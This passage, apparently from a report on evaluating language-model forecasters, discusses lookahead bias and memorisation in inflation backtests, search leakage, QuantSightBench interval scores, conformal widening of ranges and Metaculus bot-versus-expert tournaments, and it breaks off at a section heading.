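Both Murphy's test and the forecasting part of Chen and colleagues' benchmark were backtests. Inflation is a good case for seeing how far a backtest can mislead, because economists have asked language models almost the same question about past months and future months.

### An early success

*Artificial Intelligence and Inflation Forecasts* (Faria-e-Castro and Leibovici, 2024) compares forecasts of American inflation by PaLM, a leading Google model in 2023, with those in the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly survey of economists and financial analysts. In 2023 the two economists, who worked at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, told PaLM to assume that the date was, for example, 15 February 2020, to forecast inflation for that quarter and the next four, and to use no information that was unavailable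 on that day. They repeated this for each of the survey's deadlines from early 2019 to 2023 and averaged 509 answers per forecast.

They measured accuracy by mean squared error, the average of the squared misses, which penalises large misses heavily:

| Forecasts made in | Professionals | PaLM |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| 2020 | 3.94 | 2.95 |
| 2021 | 14.97 | 7.21 |
| 2022 | 2.85 | 0.59 |
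| 2023 | 0.02 | 3.00 |
| All years | 5.70 | 3.02 |

Overall, this amounts to a typical miss of about 1.7 percentage points for PaLM and 2.4 for the professionals. But only 75 of the forecasts could be checked against the inflation data then available, and about three quarters of PaLM's lead came from the 20 made in 2021, when inflation was starting to rise sharply. The professionals expected inflation to fall back towards 2% much faster than PaLM did. The result also depended on *temperature*, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. With the randomness turned off, PaLM's overall error was 5.80, slightly worse than the professionals' 5.70.

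Faria-e-Castro and Leibovici called these forecasts "in-sample" because PaLM's training text covered the years it was forecasting. They argued that PaLM had still followed the instruction, since its forecasts from February 2020 showed no sign of the pandemic, although it could closely reproduce the actual inflation rates when asked for them directly. The only exception was the first quarter of 2023, which may have been too recent for its training text. That was also the only 2023 forecast they could score, and PaLM missed by about 1.7 points while the professionals missed by about 0.1. One quarter is weak evidence, but memorisation would produce this pattern.

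### What GPT-4o remembered

Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, tested memory directly. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the name of an economic series and a date, with no documents, and asked for the value. OpenAI's stated knowledge cutoff for the model was October 2023, so they compared its answers for 1990 to September 2023 with its answers for the following 17 months:

| Series | Average error before the cutoff | Average error after the cutoff |
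|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | 0.03 points | 0.26 points |
| Inflation | 0.04 points | 0.38 points |
| GDP growth | 0.15 points | 0.95 points |
| S&P 500 share index, daily close | 0.61% | 16.87% |

The period after the cutoff includes only six quarters of GDP, but the change is too large and consistent to be an accident of the sample. GPT-4o's memory was best for recent years and well-known companies. Its average error rounded to 0.00% for the monthly change in American jobs over the nine years before the cutoff, but was 25% for the share prices of the smallest fifth of companies over the whole period from 1990.

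A test that gives the model recent values can hide this memory. When Lopez-Lira and colleagues supplied the S&P 500's two previous closes, the average error rose only from 0.50% before the cutoff to 0.64% after it. The index moves so little in a day that repeating the last value is nearly right. The memory is clearer in the direction of the move, which GPT-4o got right 81% of the time before the cutoff and 54% after it.

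A model's memory of later events can distort some steps of a pipeline more than others. Lopez-Lira and colleagues consider it usually safe to have a model copy a reported number out of an old document, because later events don't change the correct answer. Having it judge which risks in the document matter is unsafe, because it may have read which ones happened. In a backtest of a system like LEAP, extracting "14 TWh" from a report is therefore fairly safe, but labelling the report's quality or relevance is not.

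### Telling the model to forget

Lopez-Lira and colleagues also told GPT-4o not to use anything it had learned about the years after 2010, then asked it for GDP growth up to 2023. When they put the instruction only in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the average error was 0.05 points for the years after 2010, lower than the 0.11 for the years up to 2010. When they repeated the instruction in the user's message, GPT-4o declined to answer for 38 of the 51 quarters after 2010, and its average error on the other 13 was 0.59 points.

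Lopez-Lira and colleagues prove that nobody can tell from the answers alone whether the second result is a partial success. A researcher wants to know what the model would have forecast if its training text had ended in 2010, but the only model available was also trained on text from later years. An accurate forecast from that model may come from good reasoning or from memory, and a wrong one may be a real forecasting error or an imitation of what forecasters believed at the time, which is also in the training text. PaLM's failure to foresee the pandemic is therefore weak evidence that it made its forecast without using later knowledge.

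The proof doesn't rule out other kinds of evidence. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) proposes a statistical test of whether a forecast's apparent accuracy depends on memorisation. Such a test can show that a backtest is unreliable, but it can't fix it. A result that shows no memorisation is also hard to interpret, because a model that doesn't reproduce a figure in response to one prompt may still do so in response to another.

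The most useful check is to ask the model for the same kind of forecast about the real future. In *ChatMacro*, Alam, Boyle and colleagues (2026) prompted GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, every hour from May 2024 to June 2025, using nearly the same prompt as Faria-e-Castro and Leibovici. They also ran it as a backtest on dates from January 2019 to April 2024. They compared the forecasts with the Cleveland Fed's *nowcast*, an estimate of the current month's inflation before the official figure comes out.

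| Period | GPT-4 Turbo's squared error, as a multiple of the Cleveland Fed's | GPT-4 Turbo wrong on direction | Cleveland Fed wrong on direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backtest, up to the April 2023 cutoff | 2.2 | 24% | 18% |
| Backtest, after the cutoff | 12.8 | 67% | 8% |
| Live test | 7.3 | 54% | 15% |

The Cleveland Fed's forecasts were more accurate than the model's throughout, but the backtest on years the model had memorised made the gap look far smaller than it was. The model's live forecasts for the coming year also hardly changed from month to month, regardless of how inflation moved.

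One forecast shows the leak almost directly. When the prompt set the date in May 2021 and asked for inflation a year later, 17.5% of the answers were 8.6%. Inflation had not exceeded 5% in the previous ten years, and the actual figure for May 2022 was 8.53%. If nearly a fifth of the answers are this close to the outcome, averaging hundreds of them, as the PaLM study did, will pull the forecast towards it.

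### Hiding names and dates

Another remedy is *masking*, which removes names, places, numbers and dates to keep the model from identifying the event. Lopez-Lira and colleagues masked the opening statements from companies' earnings calls and asked GPT-4o to identify them. It named the company in every call by Apple, Meta or Microsoft, in 66% of calls by the largest third of companies, and in 31% of calls by the smallest third. It was much worse at identifying dates, although it placed 93% of Apple's calls in the right quarter, compared with 1% of Microsoft's.

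Companies are harder to identify from shorter masked texts. Given one masked headline at a time, GPT-4o correctly named the company for 7.5% of headlines about the largest tenth of firms, against 1.4% for random guessing. But a text with so little identifying detail may also be of little use to a forecaster.

A model can recognise a company without remembering its results. GPT-4o identified companies from bundles of masked headlines about as often after its training cutoff (29%) as before it (21%), and after the cutoff it had no results to remember. These tests therefore show that masking can't guarantee a forecast is free of memorised outcomes, at least for the large companies and national statistics that people most often forecast, but they don't prove that masked forecasts use them.

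### Leakage through the search

Even a model with no memory of the outcome can find it in a search. In *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had agents with web access estimate American economic indicators every hour until the official release. When the agents continued for five more days, their estimates jumped to the published figure. Backtests can restrict searches to pages from before a certain date to prevent this, but in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) found that later information still gets through in several ways.

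The simplest problem is a wrong date. Websites edit pages without changing the publication date, and an old article may appear beside a sidebar of current news. Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, a Japanese group of atomic bomb survivors, and limited the results to January to September 2024. The search returned a page dated 14 January that highlighted the group's Nobel Peace Prize, which the committee announced in October.

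The ranking of search results can also leak information about later events, even when every page is old. A search for "jan 6" restricted to pages from before 2020 returned articles on the mechanics of the Electoral College, which only became an obvious match after the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. A search for "wuhan" before December 2018 prominently featured the city's virology institute. Paleka and colleagues can't see inside the search engine, so they can only infer that later events affected the ranking, but it is hard to think of another explanation. For the grid planner, a similar leak would be a search that ranks an obscure 2022 report first because later writers cited it for getting 2024 right.

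To keep later information out of a backtest, researchers often remove pages that mention later events, but this creates another bias. A page that was updated after the event may originally have pointed to the wrong outcome. A forecaster working at the time would have read that misleading version, so removing the page makes the backtest easier than the real task.

Researchers can also leak the outcome through their choice of questions. Suppose someone in 2021 asked whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. A model that knows it is taking a test in 2025 can work out that the answer is no, because she would have turned 100 in 2026 and the test includes only questions whose answers are already known. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published test set, and at least 10% in another, could be answered by similar reasoning, without forecasting.

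Questions written afterwards from news reports are worse, because newspapers report what happened. One asked whether a body would turn up in a rubbish bin on a particular block in Detroit in early November 2024, which nobody would have thought to ask in October. On one such set of yes-or-no questions, even weak classifiers got over 80% right. The same bias affects questions about quantities. If a company closes early in 2025, few people will later write a question about its third-quarter revenue, although zero would have been a fair and difficult figure to forecast.

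### What a clean backtest needs

A clean backtest needs a model that can't have read the outcomes, and stated training cutoffs are not reliable enough to ensure this. OpenAI has given both April and December 2023 for GPT-4 Turbo, and Paleka and colleagues point out that material collected later in training, such as users' ratings of answers, can extend a model's knowledge beyond the stated date. They recommend leaving a gap of a few months after the cutoff, or counting only outcomes from after the model's release. Since developers now release models soon after their cutoffs, the two rules give similar start dates for the test.

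Little time may have passed since the model's training cutoff, so some researchers run their main test on the years before it and add a small check on the months after. Lopez-Lira and colleagues show that such a small sample can't distinguish skill from even substantial memorisation. If there are enough outcomes after the cutoff, they should be the main test. *Large Language Models* (2024), a methodological framework for economists, gives a more optimistic account, in which careful choice of model and research design can manage the leakage. For example, a researcher can use a model whose training text is known to end earlier, but the result then applies to that model, which may not be the one people want to use.

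The documents need the same care. The safest ones are copies saved at the time or articles from news sources with trustworthy dates. The search should use plain keyword matching or a vector model from before the forecast date. Either may find worse evidence than a modern search would, so the backtest will probably understate what the system could do today, which is better than overstating it.

Economic figures bring a further problem, because statistical agencies revise them. Suppose a ministry estimated a country's data centre use at 8 TWh in 2020 and 9 TWh in 2022, then in 2025 raised the 2022 figure to 10 TWh after finding operators it had missed. Someone backtests a forecast for 2024, when use turned out to be 12 TWh, by assuming that the growth of the previous two years repeats:

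forecast from the figures as first published = 9 × (9 / 8) ≈ 10.1 TWh

forecast from the revised figures = 10 × (10 / 8) = 12.5 TWh

The first forecast misses by 1.9 TWh and the second by 0.5 TWh. Both use the same formula, but the revised figure contains information that no forecaster had in 2022. Company accounts can cause the same problem. Paleka and colleagues give the example of Enron, which drastically revised its 1998–2001 earnings in 2002, and many databases no longer show the original numbers.

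Revisions also affect test results, so the tester has to decide in advance which version of a figure counts as correct. Lopez-Lira and colleagues asked for the earliest estimate of GDP growth, inflation and jobs, and checked the answers against the Philadelphia Fed's archive of first-published figures. Alam and colleagues scored their inflation forecasts against the figures as of August 2025. Either choice is defensible, but a later revision shouldn't count against a forecast of the first estimate.

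Finally, the outcomes should not all depend on one event. Paleka and colleagues describe a forecaster who bets on the winner of an election and bases every other prediction for the following year on that result. This forecaster will look brilliant half the time. The 2021 inflation surge had a similar effect on the PaLM study, making its 75 forecasts closer to one lucky or unlucky guess than to 75 separate tests.

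Researchers can avoid most of these problems by writing the questions after the models' cutoffs, as in the QuantSightBench test, or by running live tests, as in the Metaculus tournaments.

### Against models built for number series

Forecasters have long used statistical models that extend a series of numbers. A standard one, ARIMA, predicts the next value from recent values and recent errors. Newer *time-series foundation models* do the same job after training on many series. These models take little compute and are hard to beat, so there has to be a good reason to use a language model when they are available.

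Xu and colleagues conclude in their survey that current evidence does not establish that language models extend number series more accurately than specialised models. They cite an experiment in which other researchers removed the language model from several forecasting systems built around one, and accuracy stayed the same or improved. They think language models are most useful when the evidence, such as a new policy or an outbreak report, isn't in the numbers yet. Even then, a system that reads such reports may be no more accurate than a specialised model, and it uses far more computing power.

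The live test by Zhao and colleagues is the kind of task where reading should help. Four models with web search estimated sixteen indicators, including GDP, inflation and house sales, for official releases between December 2025 and May 2026. The score first works out how far each estimate departed from the median forecast of the economists surveyed by Bloomberg. It then uses past market reactions to convert that departure into a predicted move in American share prices, and compares the prediction with the actual move:

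score = (E₀ − E) / (E₀ + E)

Here E is the sum of the model's squared errors and E₀ is the same sum for the economists' median, so a score of zero means a tie. GPT-5 scored +0.004, a statistical tie. The other three models did modestly worse than the economists. Two of them still beat ARIMA, and the third, the small Qwen3-80B, matched it.

The agents' lead over ARIMA is weak evidence of skill with number series, because ARIMA had only each indicator's own history up to the start of the forecasting period, whereas the agents could read the news until the release. The score also makes differences look small, because share prices move for many reasons and even perfect estimates would not score 1. When forecasts were instead measured by the returns from simulated bets on the outcomes, the Cleveland Fed and the Bloomberg economists both beat all four agents on inflation. GPT-5 with a search tool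 clearly forecasts better than GPT-4 Turbo without one, but inflation, where the PaLM study reported its early success, was still a weak point in 2026.

Access to the news doesn't guarantee that a model uses it sensibly. Jang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What If TSF*, gave models the history of a series, such as the price of natural gas, the value of the dollar or a party's support in opinion polls, together with a written scenario for the future. They kept the history fixed and changed only the scenario, then compared each forecast with the same model's forecast without one. They checked four things:

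- A scenario that should push the price up raises the forecast.
- Opposite scenarios move it in opposite directions.
- A stronger version of the same scenario moves it further.
- Irrelevant news leaves it roughly where it was.

Two experts in each field, who had not written the scenarios, checked that the expected responses followed from the text. Jang and colleagues also measured whether a description of what really happened made the forecasts more accurate. Models that became more accurate with these descriptions did not consistently respond correctly to the alternative scenarios. A model may therefore forecast better when given a report and still poorly predict what would happen if the report had said something else.

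The tests used only periods in which three time-series foundation models had all forecast too high or all forecast too low. That is sensible for studying scenarios, because something the past values didn't reflect had probably happened. But any gain from the text is likely to be larger than in an ordinary month, when past values are a good guide.

The grid planner could run the same four checks on her own system in an afternoon, without waiting for 2027. She would ask for a forecast with no scenario, then with a halt to new construction, a two-year halt, a building boom, and a story about a football final. If the halt raises the forecast, or the football story changes it by 2 TWh, she has found a fault that a backtest on the total would not have revealed.

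## Testing forecast ranges on 1,000 questions: QuantSightBench

If a model forecasts with 90% probability that electricity use in 2027 will be between 16 and 25 TWh, the grid planner needs to know how often the model's 90% ranges contain the true value. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) measured this in April 2026 for eleven models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

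Models often give a range without being asked. When Qin and Andriushchenko asked GPT-5.1 for Montreal's population in 2027, it forecast 4.76 million for the metropolitan area, with a "plausible range" of 4.52 to 4.96 million. Nobody can check the calibration of such ranges, because "plausible" could mean a 50% or a 95% chance. In their test, Qin and Andriushchenko therefore asked for ranges with a stated probability, usually 90%.

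### Building the test

Qin and Andriushchenko made their 1,000 questions from news articles, using a method from *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025). One language model reads an article and writes up to three questions, each with background, a rule for settling it and an answer taken from the article. A second model discards unclear questions and rewrites any that give the answer away. The rewriting matters because over 40% of the questions that Chandak and colleagues had selected contained their own answer. Qin and Andriushchenko kept only questions with numerical answers, which Chandak and colleagues had thrown out.

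About a quarter of the questions concern business, finance and technology, and 18.5% concern politics. Few questions resemble the grid planner's, because science, health and the environment together make up only 7%.

The questions come from articles with resolution dates between September 2025 and January 2026. To limit leakage, Qin and Andriushchenko used only models with a documented knowledge cutoff before September 2025. They also built a fixed archive of about 320,000 articles from January to August 2025 for the models to search. They tested each model in three settings:

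- **Question only.** The model relies on what it learned in training.
- **Background added.** The model also gets a short explanation of the subject.
- **Search allowed.** The model writes its own queries, receives one to five articles for each, judges whether they are relevant and decides whether to search again.

### Scoring a range

Coverage is a simple count. If l and u are a range's lower and upper bounds and y is the true value, then

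coverage = (number of questions where l ≤ y ≤ u) / (number of questions)

Because coverage ignores width, Qin and Andriushchenko also used the *interval score*, which the statistician Robert Winkler proposed in 1972. For a range with stated probability 1 − α, it is

score = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance from y to the nearest bound, if y is outside the range)

A lower score is better. For a 90% range, α is 0.1, so each unit by which the true value misses the range adds 20 points, while each unit of width adds one. Raising the upper bound by one unit always adds one point for width, but removes 20 points if the true value is higher still. The change lowers the expected score as long as the chance of a higher value is above 1 in 20, so a forecaster does best by putting the upper bound where it estimates a 5% chance of a higher value. The same reasoning leaves a 5% chance below the lower bound,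 so the best range to report is the one the forecaster believes has a 90% chance of containing the true value.

The plain score is in the units of the question, so an average over 1,000 questions would depend almost entirely on the few with the largest numbers. Qin and Andriushchenko avoid this by first taking the logarithm of the two bounds and the true value. The width becomes log(u/l), and the size of a miss becomes the logarithm of the ratio between the true value and the nearest bound. Missing by 20% then adds the same penalty whether the quantity is 14 TWh or 14 million people. Taking logarithms keeps the values in the same order, so a forecaster still gets its best expected score by reporting the 5% and 95% points it actually believes. The average over all questions is the *mean log interval score*.

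Suppose the true value is 180, and two forecasters give 90% ranges of 100 to 150 and 80 to 200. With natural logarithms, their scores are:

log(150/100) + 20 × log(180/150) = 0.41 + 3.65 ≈ 4.05

log(200/80) ≈ 0.92

The wider range scores much better, because missing the true value added nine times as much to the narrow range's score as its width did. If the true value had been 140, both ranges would have contained it and the narrow one would have scored better, with 0.41 against 0.92.

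The logarithm exists only for positive numbers, so this score can't handle quantities that can be negative, such as a company's profit, a change in employment or a winter temperature. A forecast of 0 to 5 deaths also gets an infinitely bad score, even if there are three, because log(5/0) is infinite. Qin and Andriushchenko don't explain how they treated such cases. For these quantities, a user can go back to the plain interval score and compare only forecasts made in the same units.

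### Ranges that were too narrow

No model reached 90% coverage. These are some of the results with search allowed:

| Model | 90% ranges that contained the true value |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.1% |
| Grok 4 | 76.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 74.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68.0% |
| GLM-4.7 | 62.7% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 61.5% |

With 1,000 questions, chance could move each coverage figure up or down by about 2.5 points. The models fall short of 90% by much more than that, but the ranking of models with similar coverage is uncertain. GPT-5.1 had a clearly better interval score than GPT-5.4, although its coverage was slightly lower. Sonnet 4.5's ranges were fairly wide and still missed nearly a third of the outcomes, so its estimates were often far off as well as overconfident.

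All the models gave wider ranges, relative to the true value, on questions where their estimates were further off. The width of a range was therefore some guide to how hard the question was, but the models didn't widen their ranges enough.

Coverage fell as the true values grew. For values between 1 and 10, most models had coverage above 80%. For values above 100,000, most had coverage below 65%, and several were below 50%. Interval scores were also poor for several models on values below 1, many of which are rates or percentages. Qin and Andriushchenko conclude that models have a weak sense of scale.

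Unit mistakes may explain part of this. GPT-5.4's mean log interval score was 7.32, and it missed about a quarter of the questions. Even if the widths of its ranges account for one point of that score, its average miss was by a factor of more than three. A few enormous errors could produce that average. A model that answers in millions when the answer should be in single units is wrong by a factor of a million, which adds 276 points to its score on that question. Twenty such errors in 1,000 questions would add 5.5 to the mean score. Qin and Andriushchenko did not count unit errors, so this is only a guess, though models make the same mistake with company filings.

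### What helped, and what didn't

Forecasts were worse after more searches, with coverage across all models of about 86% after one search and 65% after five. Qin and Andriushchenko attribute this to models searching more on harder questions, since models decide when to search again. That is the most likely explanation, but these figures can't rule out that extra reading made some models overconfident.

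Comparing settings is more informative because the questions stay the same. Adding background generally helped. Adding search helped the weaker models most, especially GLM-4.7 and DeepSeek v3.2. It helped the strongest models much less and may have hurt two of the strong ones. GPT-5.1's coverage was 76 to 78% with background alone, depending on how long it reasoned, and 74.6% with search. Sonnet 4.5's was 70 to 73% with background alone and 68.0% with search. These drops are small enough to be partly chance, and the search runs may have used other settings. Still, access to news evidently did not fix the overconfidence.

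Longer reasoning helped some models. Claude Opus 4.5's coverage rose from 65.4% at the lowest reasoning setting to 72.6% at the highest, but GPT-5.1 did best at the middle setting.

The simplest improvement was to tell the model how likely its range should be to contain the true value. When Qin and Andriushchenko asked GPT-5.4 for a range without giving this probability, coverage was 68.2%. Asking for a 90% range raised coverage to 75.3% and improved the mean log interval score from 11.44 to 7.32. Opus 4.6 gained almost as much. When asked for 80%, 90% and 95% ranges, three models widened their ranges as the level rose, but not enough, and coverage fell further short of the target at higher levels.

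Nobody seems to have published QuantSightBench results for models released since April 2026. The organisers of ForecastBench reported in July 2026 that the best models had likely matched superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, at estimating the probabilities of events. That result doesn't show whether newer models give better ranges.

### Answers that were already public

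Qin and Andriushchenko print three sample questions. Two had been settled before September 2025, when the test period began.

One QuantSightBench question is how much climate finance developed nations agreed to provide each year by 2035. The answer is $300 billion, which UN Climate Change announced on 24 November 2024 in *COP29 UN Climate Conference Agrees to Triple Finance to Developing Countries* (2024). A model could easily have learned this figure in training, in which case it would be recalling the answer rather than forecasting it.

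Another question is how many deaths officials had confirmed by October 2025 in the crash of Air India Flight 171. The answer is 260. PTI's *DNA test identifies last victim of Ahmedabad plane crash* (2025) reported on 28 June that officials had identified the last victim and put the toll at 260. The Hindustan Times gave the same number the next day in Pathak's *DNA profiling for plane crash victims ends, toll stands at 260* (2025). The benchmark's archive includes that newspaper, so a single search may have been enough to find the answer.

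The remaining sample question has a different fault. The language model that wrote it apparently mistook a forecast for a result. The question asks for the silver market's supply deficit in 2025, and the answer key gives 117.6 million ounces. That figure is a forecast that the Silver Institute, an industry association, published in April 2025 in *Green Economy and Artificial Intelligence Contributed to the Record High* (2025). The institute's estimate had fallen to 95 million by November, according to Informist's *Silver Institute says market to remain in deficit for fifth consecutive year* (2025), and to 40.3 million in its April 2026 research, according to Reuters' *Silver faces sixth year of deficit with stock drawdown raising squeeze risks* (2026). A model that forecast 35 to 60 million would have been right about the silver market but marked wrong, while a model that copied the April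 2025 forecast would have scored well.

Settled questions make coverage look better than it is. Suppose a share s of the questions had public answers, and the model's ranges contained all of them. Gemini 3.1 Pro's coverage on the real forecasts would then be

(0.791 − s) / (1 − s)

If s were 10%, that would be 76.8%, and if s were 36%, it would be 67.3%. The true share is unknown and can't be estimated from three examples that the researchers picked. The 36% comes from a check by Chandak and colleagues, who warn that newspapers report some events late. They had a model with web search find the earliest date on which each question in their own test set could have been settled, and only 64% of the questions passed. Qin and Andriushchenko describe a filter to remove questions that a model could answer by recalling facts, but at least two such questions got through.

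Wrong answer keys mostly have the opposite effect, lowering coverage. If 5% of the keys were wrong, and good ranges always missed them, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have coverage of 85.5% instead of 90%. That isn't enough to explain 79%, let alone 62%. The eleven models that Hobor and colleagues tested on published statistics were also badly overconfident. So the general finding of overconfidence is sound, but the exact percentages are not, and a small lead for one model could come from better memory or a luckier search. Rerunning the test without the questions whose answers are already in the archive would settle much of this.

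Qin and Andriushchenko also didn't compare the models with people or a simple statistical rule on the same questions. A calibrated forecaster should reach 90% on any mix of questions by giving wider ranges for the harder ones. But the test can't show whether a careful person would have given narrower or more accurate ranges. The Metaculus tournaments come closer to making that comparison.

### Checking twenty forecasts

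Regular users of these systems can run a small live test. Before each outcome is known, they write down the question, the unit, the 90% range, and the publication that will provide the answer. After twenty outcomes, they count how many fell outside their ranges.

A forecaster whose ranges really contain the true value 90% of the time will miss two out of twenty on average. The probability of exactly k misses is

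C(20, k) × 0.1^k × 0.9^(20 − k)

where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the twenty forecasts miss. Adding this up for zero to four misses gives 95.7%, so five or more happen only about 4% of the time. Five misses are therefore good evidence that the ranges are too narrow.

Fewer than five misses in 20 forecasts is not good evidence that 90% ranges are well calibrated. A system with true coverage of 79%, like Gemini 3.1 Pro in the benchmark, would still pass this check about 59% of the time. A check on 100 forecasts is much more reliable. A calibrated forecaster would miss sixteen or more about 4% of the time, and the 79% system would do so about 90% of the time.

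These probabilities assume that the misses are unrelated. If all twenty forecasts are about data centres in neighbouring countries, one building boom could produce ten misses at once. The planner would do better to spread her questions over several subjects and dates, and to use figures that come out soon, such as monthly electricity demand. To see whether the model adds anything, she should also compare its interval scores with those of a simple rule, such as last year's value plus or minus the largest change in the past ten years.

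### Widening ranges from past errors

Once she has a record of past forecasts, she can use the misses to decide how much to widen new ranges, as Hobor and colleagues did. The standard method for this is *conformal prediction*.

In *LLMs are Overconfident*, Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) asked small models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI for ranges on estimation puzzles from a school science contest, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania. The answers are powers of ten. The models' 99% ranges contained the answer only about 65% of the time. Asking for a higher confidence level hardly changed the result. GPT-4o-mini's 90% ranges contained the answer 63% of the time, its 95% ranges 59% and its 99% ranges 64%.

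The researchers used 500 puzzles to measure the errors and another 500 to test the correction. The method has four steps:

1. For each past forecast, calculate the larger of l − y and y − u. This is the distance by which the range missed, or a negative number if the range contained the true value.
2. Sort the n results from smallest to largest.
3. For 90% ranges, find the result in position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up.
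4. Lower the bottom and raise the top of each new range by that amount.

Suppose the planner has twenty past forecasts, five of which missed. If the quantities differ in size, she should measure the misses as ratios, which amounts to working with logarithms. The five true values fell outside the nearest bound by factors of 1.05, 1.08, 1.12, 1.20 and 1.60. She ranks the twenty forecasts from smallest miss to largest and takes position 0.9 × 21 = 18.9, rounded up to 19. That is the second-largest miss, 1.20, so she divides each new lower bound by 1.20 and multiplies each upper bound by 1.20. A range of 16 to 25 TWh becomes 13.3 to 30 TWh.

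If the new forecast is just like the 20 old ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 21 places when all the errors are ranked together. The chance that it is no larger than the 19th-smallest old error is therefore at least 19 in 21, or 90.5%. This guarantee holds however the model produced its ranges. With fewer than nine past forecasts, the required position is beyond the end of the list, and no finite widening guarantees 90%. A 99% guarantee requires at least 99 past forecasts.

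In the experiment, the correction brought coverage close to the stated level for all three models. It also improved the interval score by about 25% for 90% ranges and 59% for 99% ranges, so the gain in coverage outweighed the extra width. As an alternative that needs no past outcomes, Epstein and colleagues read off the probabilities the model gives to each possible answer. For GPT-4o-mini's 90% ranges, this raised coverage from 63% to 85% but worsened the interval score.

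The guarantee holds only on average over all the sets of past forecasts the planner might have collected. Because her set has only twenty forecasts, there is about a 7% chance that the widened ranges' true coverage is below 80%.

It is also an average over all kinds of question. QuantSightBench's models did much worse on quantities above 100,000 than on those below 10, so a single widening factor would leave the ranges for large quantities too narrow and make those for small quantities needlessly wide. The planner could calculate a separate factor for each group, but would need enough past forecasts in each.

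The most serious failure occurs when the new question isn't like the old ones. Errors on next month's demand are a poor guide to errors on a total several years away, which will usually be larger. Changing the model, prompt or document collection makes the old record less relevant, and a sudden construction boom can do the same even if the system does not change. Past errors from a leaky backtest are misleading because they are too small, so the method will produce ranges that are too narrow but still come with a guarantee.

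For 2027, the planner would therefore ideally use a record of yearly totals that the same system had forecast equally far ahead, but she is unlikely to have one. She could widen the range by at least the factor from her shorter forecasts, using judgement to decide how much more to add, but she couldn't honestly call the result a 90% range.

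## Numerical forecasts against human experts: the Metaculus tournaments

QuantSightBench tested language models but not people. Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, compares the two in its FutureEval tournaments. Developers enter *bots*, programs that use a language model to research a question and submit a forecast. A team of ten professional forecasters, or Pros, answers some of the same questions. Metaculus chooses the Pros for their record on the platform and for explaining their reasoning clearly. Everyone has to forecast before the outcome exists, so it can't leak into the forecasts, as it does in many backtests.

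### How a tournament works

The spring 2026 tournament ran from January to April, with 173 bots and 297 scored questions. About 56% of the questions were yes-or-no, 31% were numerical and 13% were multiple-choice. One numerical question asked for the average price of regular gasoline in the United States in April 2026. The answer, from the US government's energy statistics, was $4.103 a gallon.

Each question comes with *resolution rules*, which set out in advance what will count as the answer and where it will come from. The grid planner could write such a rule for her own question: "the grid operator's first published estimate of the electricity used in calendar year 2027 by commercial data centres and companies' own server rooms, in TWh; void if the operator publishes nothing by the end of 2028". This fixes the definition, avoiding the problem she had when she compared the ministry's figure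 with the operator's, and settles which version counts if the operator later revises its estimate. Good rules are hard to write. Metaculus annulled 30 of the 327 questions it launched that season, including one for the Pros that was too ambiguous to settle.

The Pros had three days to answer each question, and they could see and discuss one another's forecasts. The bots had the last hour and a half of those three days, so the two sides' final forecasts date from nearly the same time. Metaculus hid the Pros' forecasts from the bots so that no bot could copy them.

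Metaculus then compares a team of ten bots with the ten Pros on the questions that both answered (99 in spring). It selects the bots by their scores on the other questions, because choosing those that did best on the shared questions would reward luck. For a numerical question, a team's forecast is the average of its members' probability distributions.

The *head-to-head score* compares the probabilities that the two teams gave to what actually happened:

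score = 100 × ln(bot team's probability / Pro team's probability)

Zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the Pros did better. Suppose the bots give an event a 70% chance and the Pros give it 80%. If the event happens, the bots score 100 × ln(0.7 / 0.8) = −13.4. If it doesn't, they score 100 × ln(0.3 / 0.2) = +40.5.

On numerical questions, the score uses the height of each team's probability curve at the true value. Suppose both teams expect data centres to use 20 TWh, but the bots' bell curve has a standard deviation of 2 TWh and the Pros' has a standard deviation of 3 TWh. If the true figure is 21 TWh, the bots gain 34 points for their narrower forecast. If it is 26 TWh, they lose 209 points. Like the interval score, this is a proper scoring rule that heavily penalizes overconfidence.

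### How the gap closed

Metaculus has published six comparisons between bots and Pros:

| Season | Bot team's average score | Pros significantly ahead? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

A score of −20.03 means that, on a typical question, the bots gave the actual outcome about 82% as much probability as the Pros did. The spring score of −1.25 corresponds to about 99%. Its 95% interval runs from −4.87 to 2.37, so the bots may have been slightly worse or slightly better than the Pros, but the interval excludes a gap close to the one in 2025. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the further change from spring to summer was too small to be significant.

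The fall in early 2025 may have been due more to a change in the questions than to the bots. The 2024 tournaments had only yes-or-no questions, and Metaculus suggests that the numerical and multiple-choice questions it added afterwards were harder for bots.

The Pros' remaining advantage is clearer when forecasters are compared individually. In spring, nine of the ten Pros outscored every individual bot, but in summer only four did. The Pros also had the better forecast on 64% of the spring questions that both groups answered, though the bots' wins were by larger margins. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that in August 2026 bots held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, a separate contest open to both people and bots. De Neufville works with a company that makes forecasting bots.

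Better models explain only part of the improvement. Metaculus runs its own simple bots, which give the same short prompt to different models. At least one of them reached the top ten in every tournament before spring 2026. That spring, the best of them used GPT-5.1 and came 18th. The bots above it mostly did more elaborate research or combined several forecasts. A user who asks a chatbot for a forecast in a single prompt therefore shouldn't expect it to be as accurate as the bot team.

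### The numerical questions

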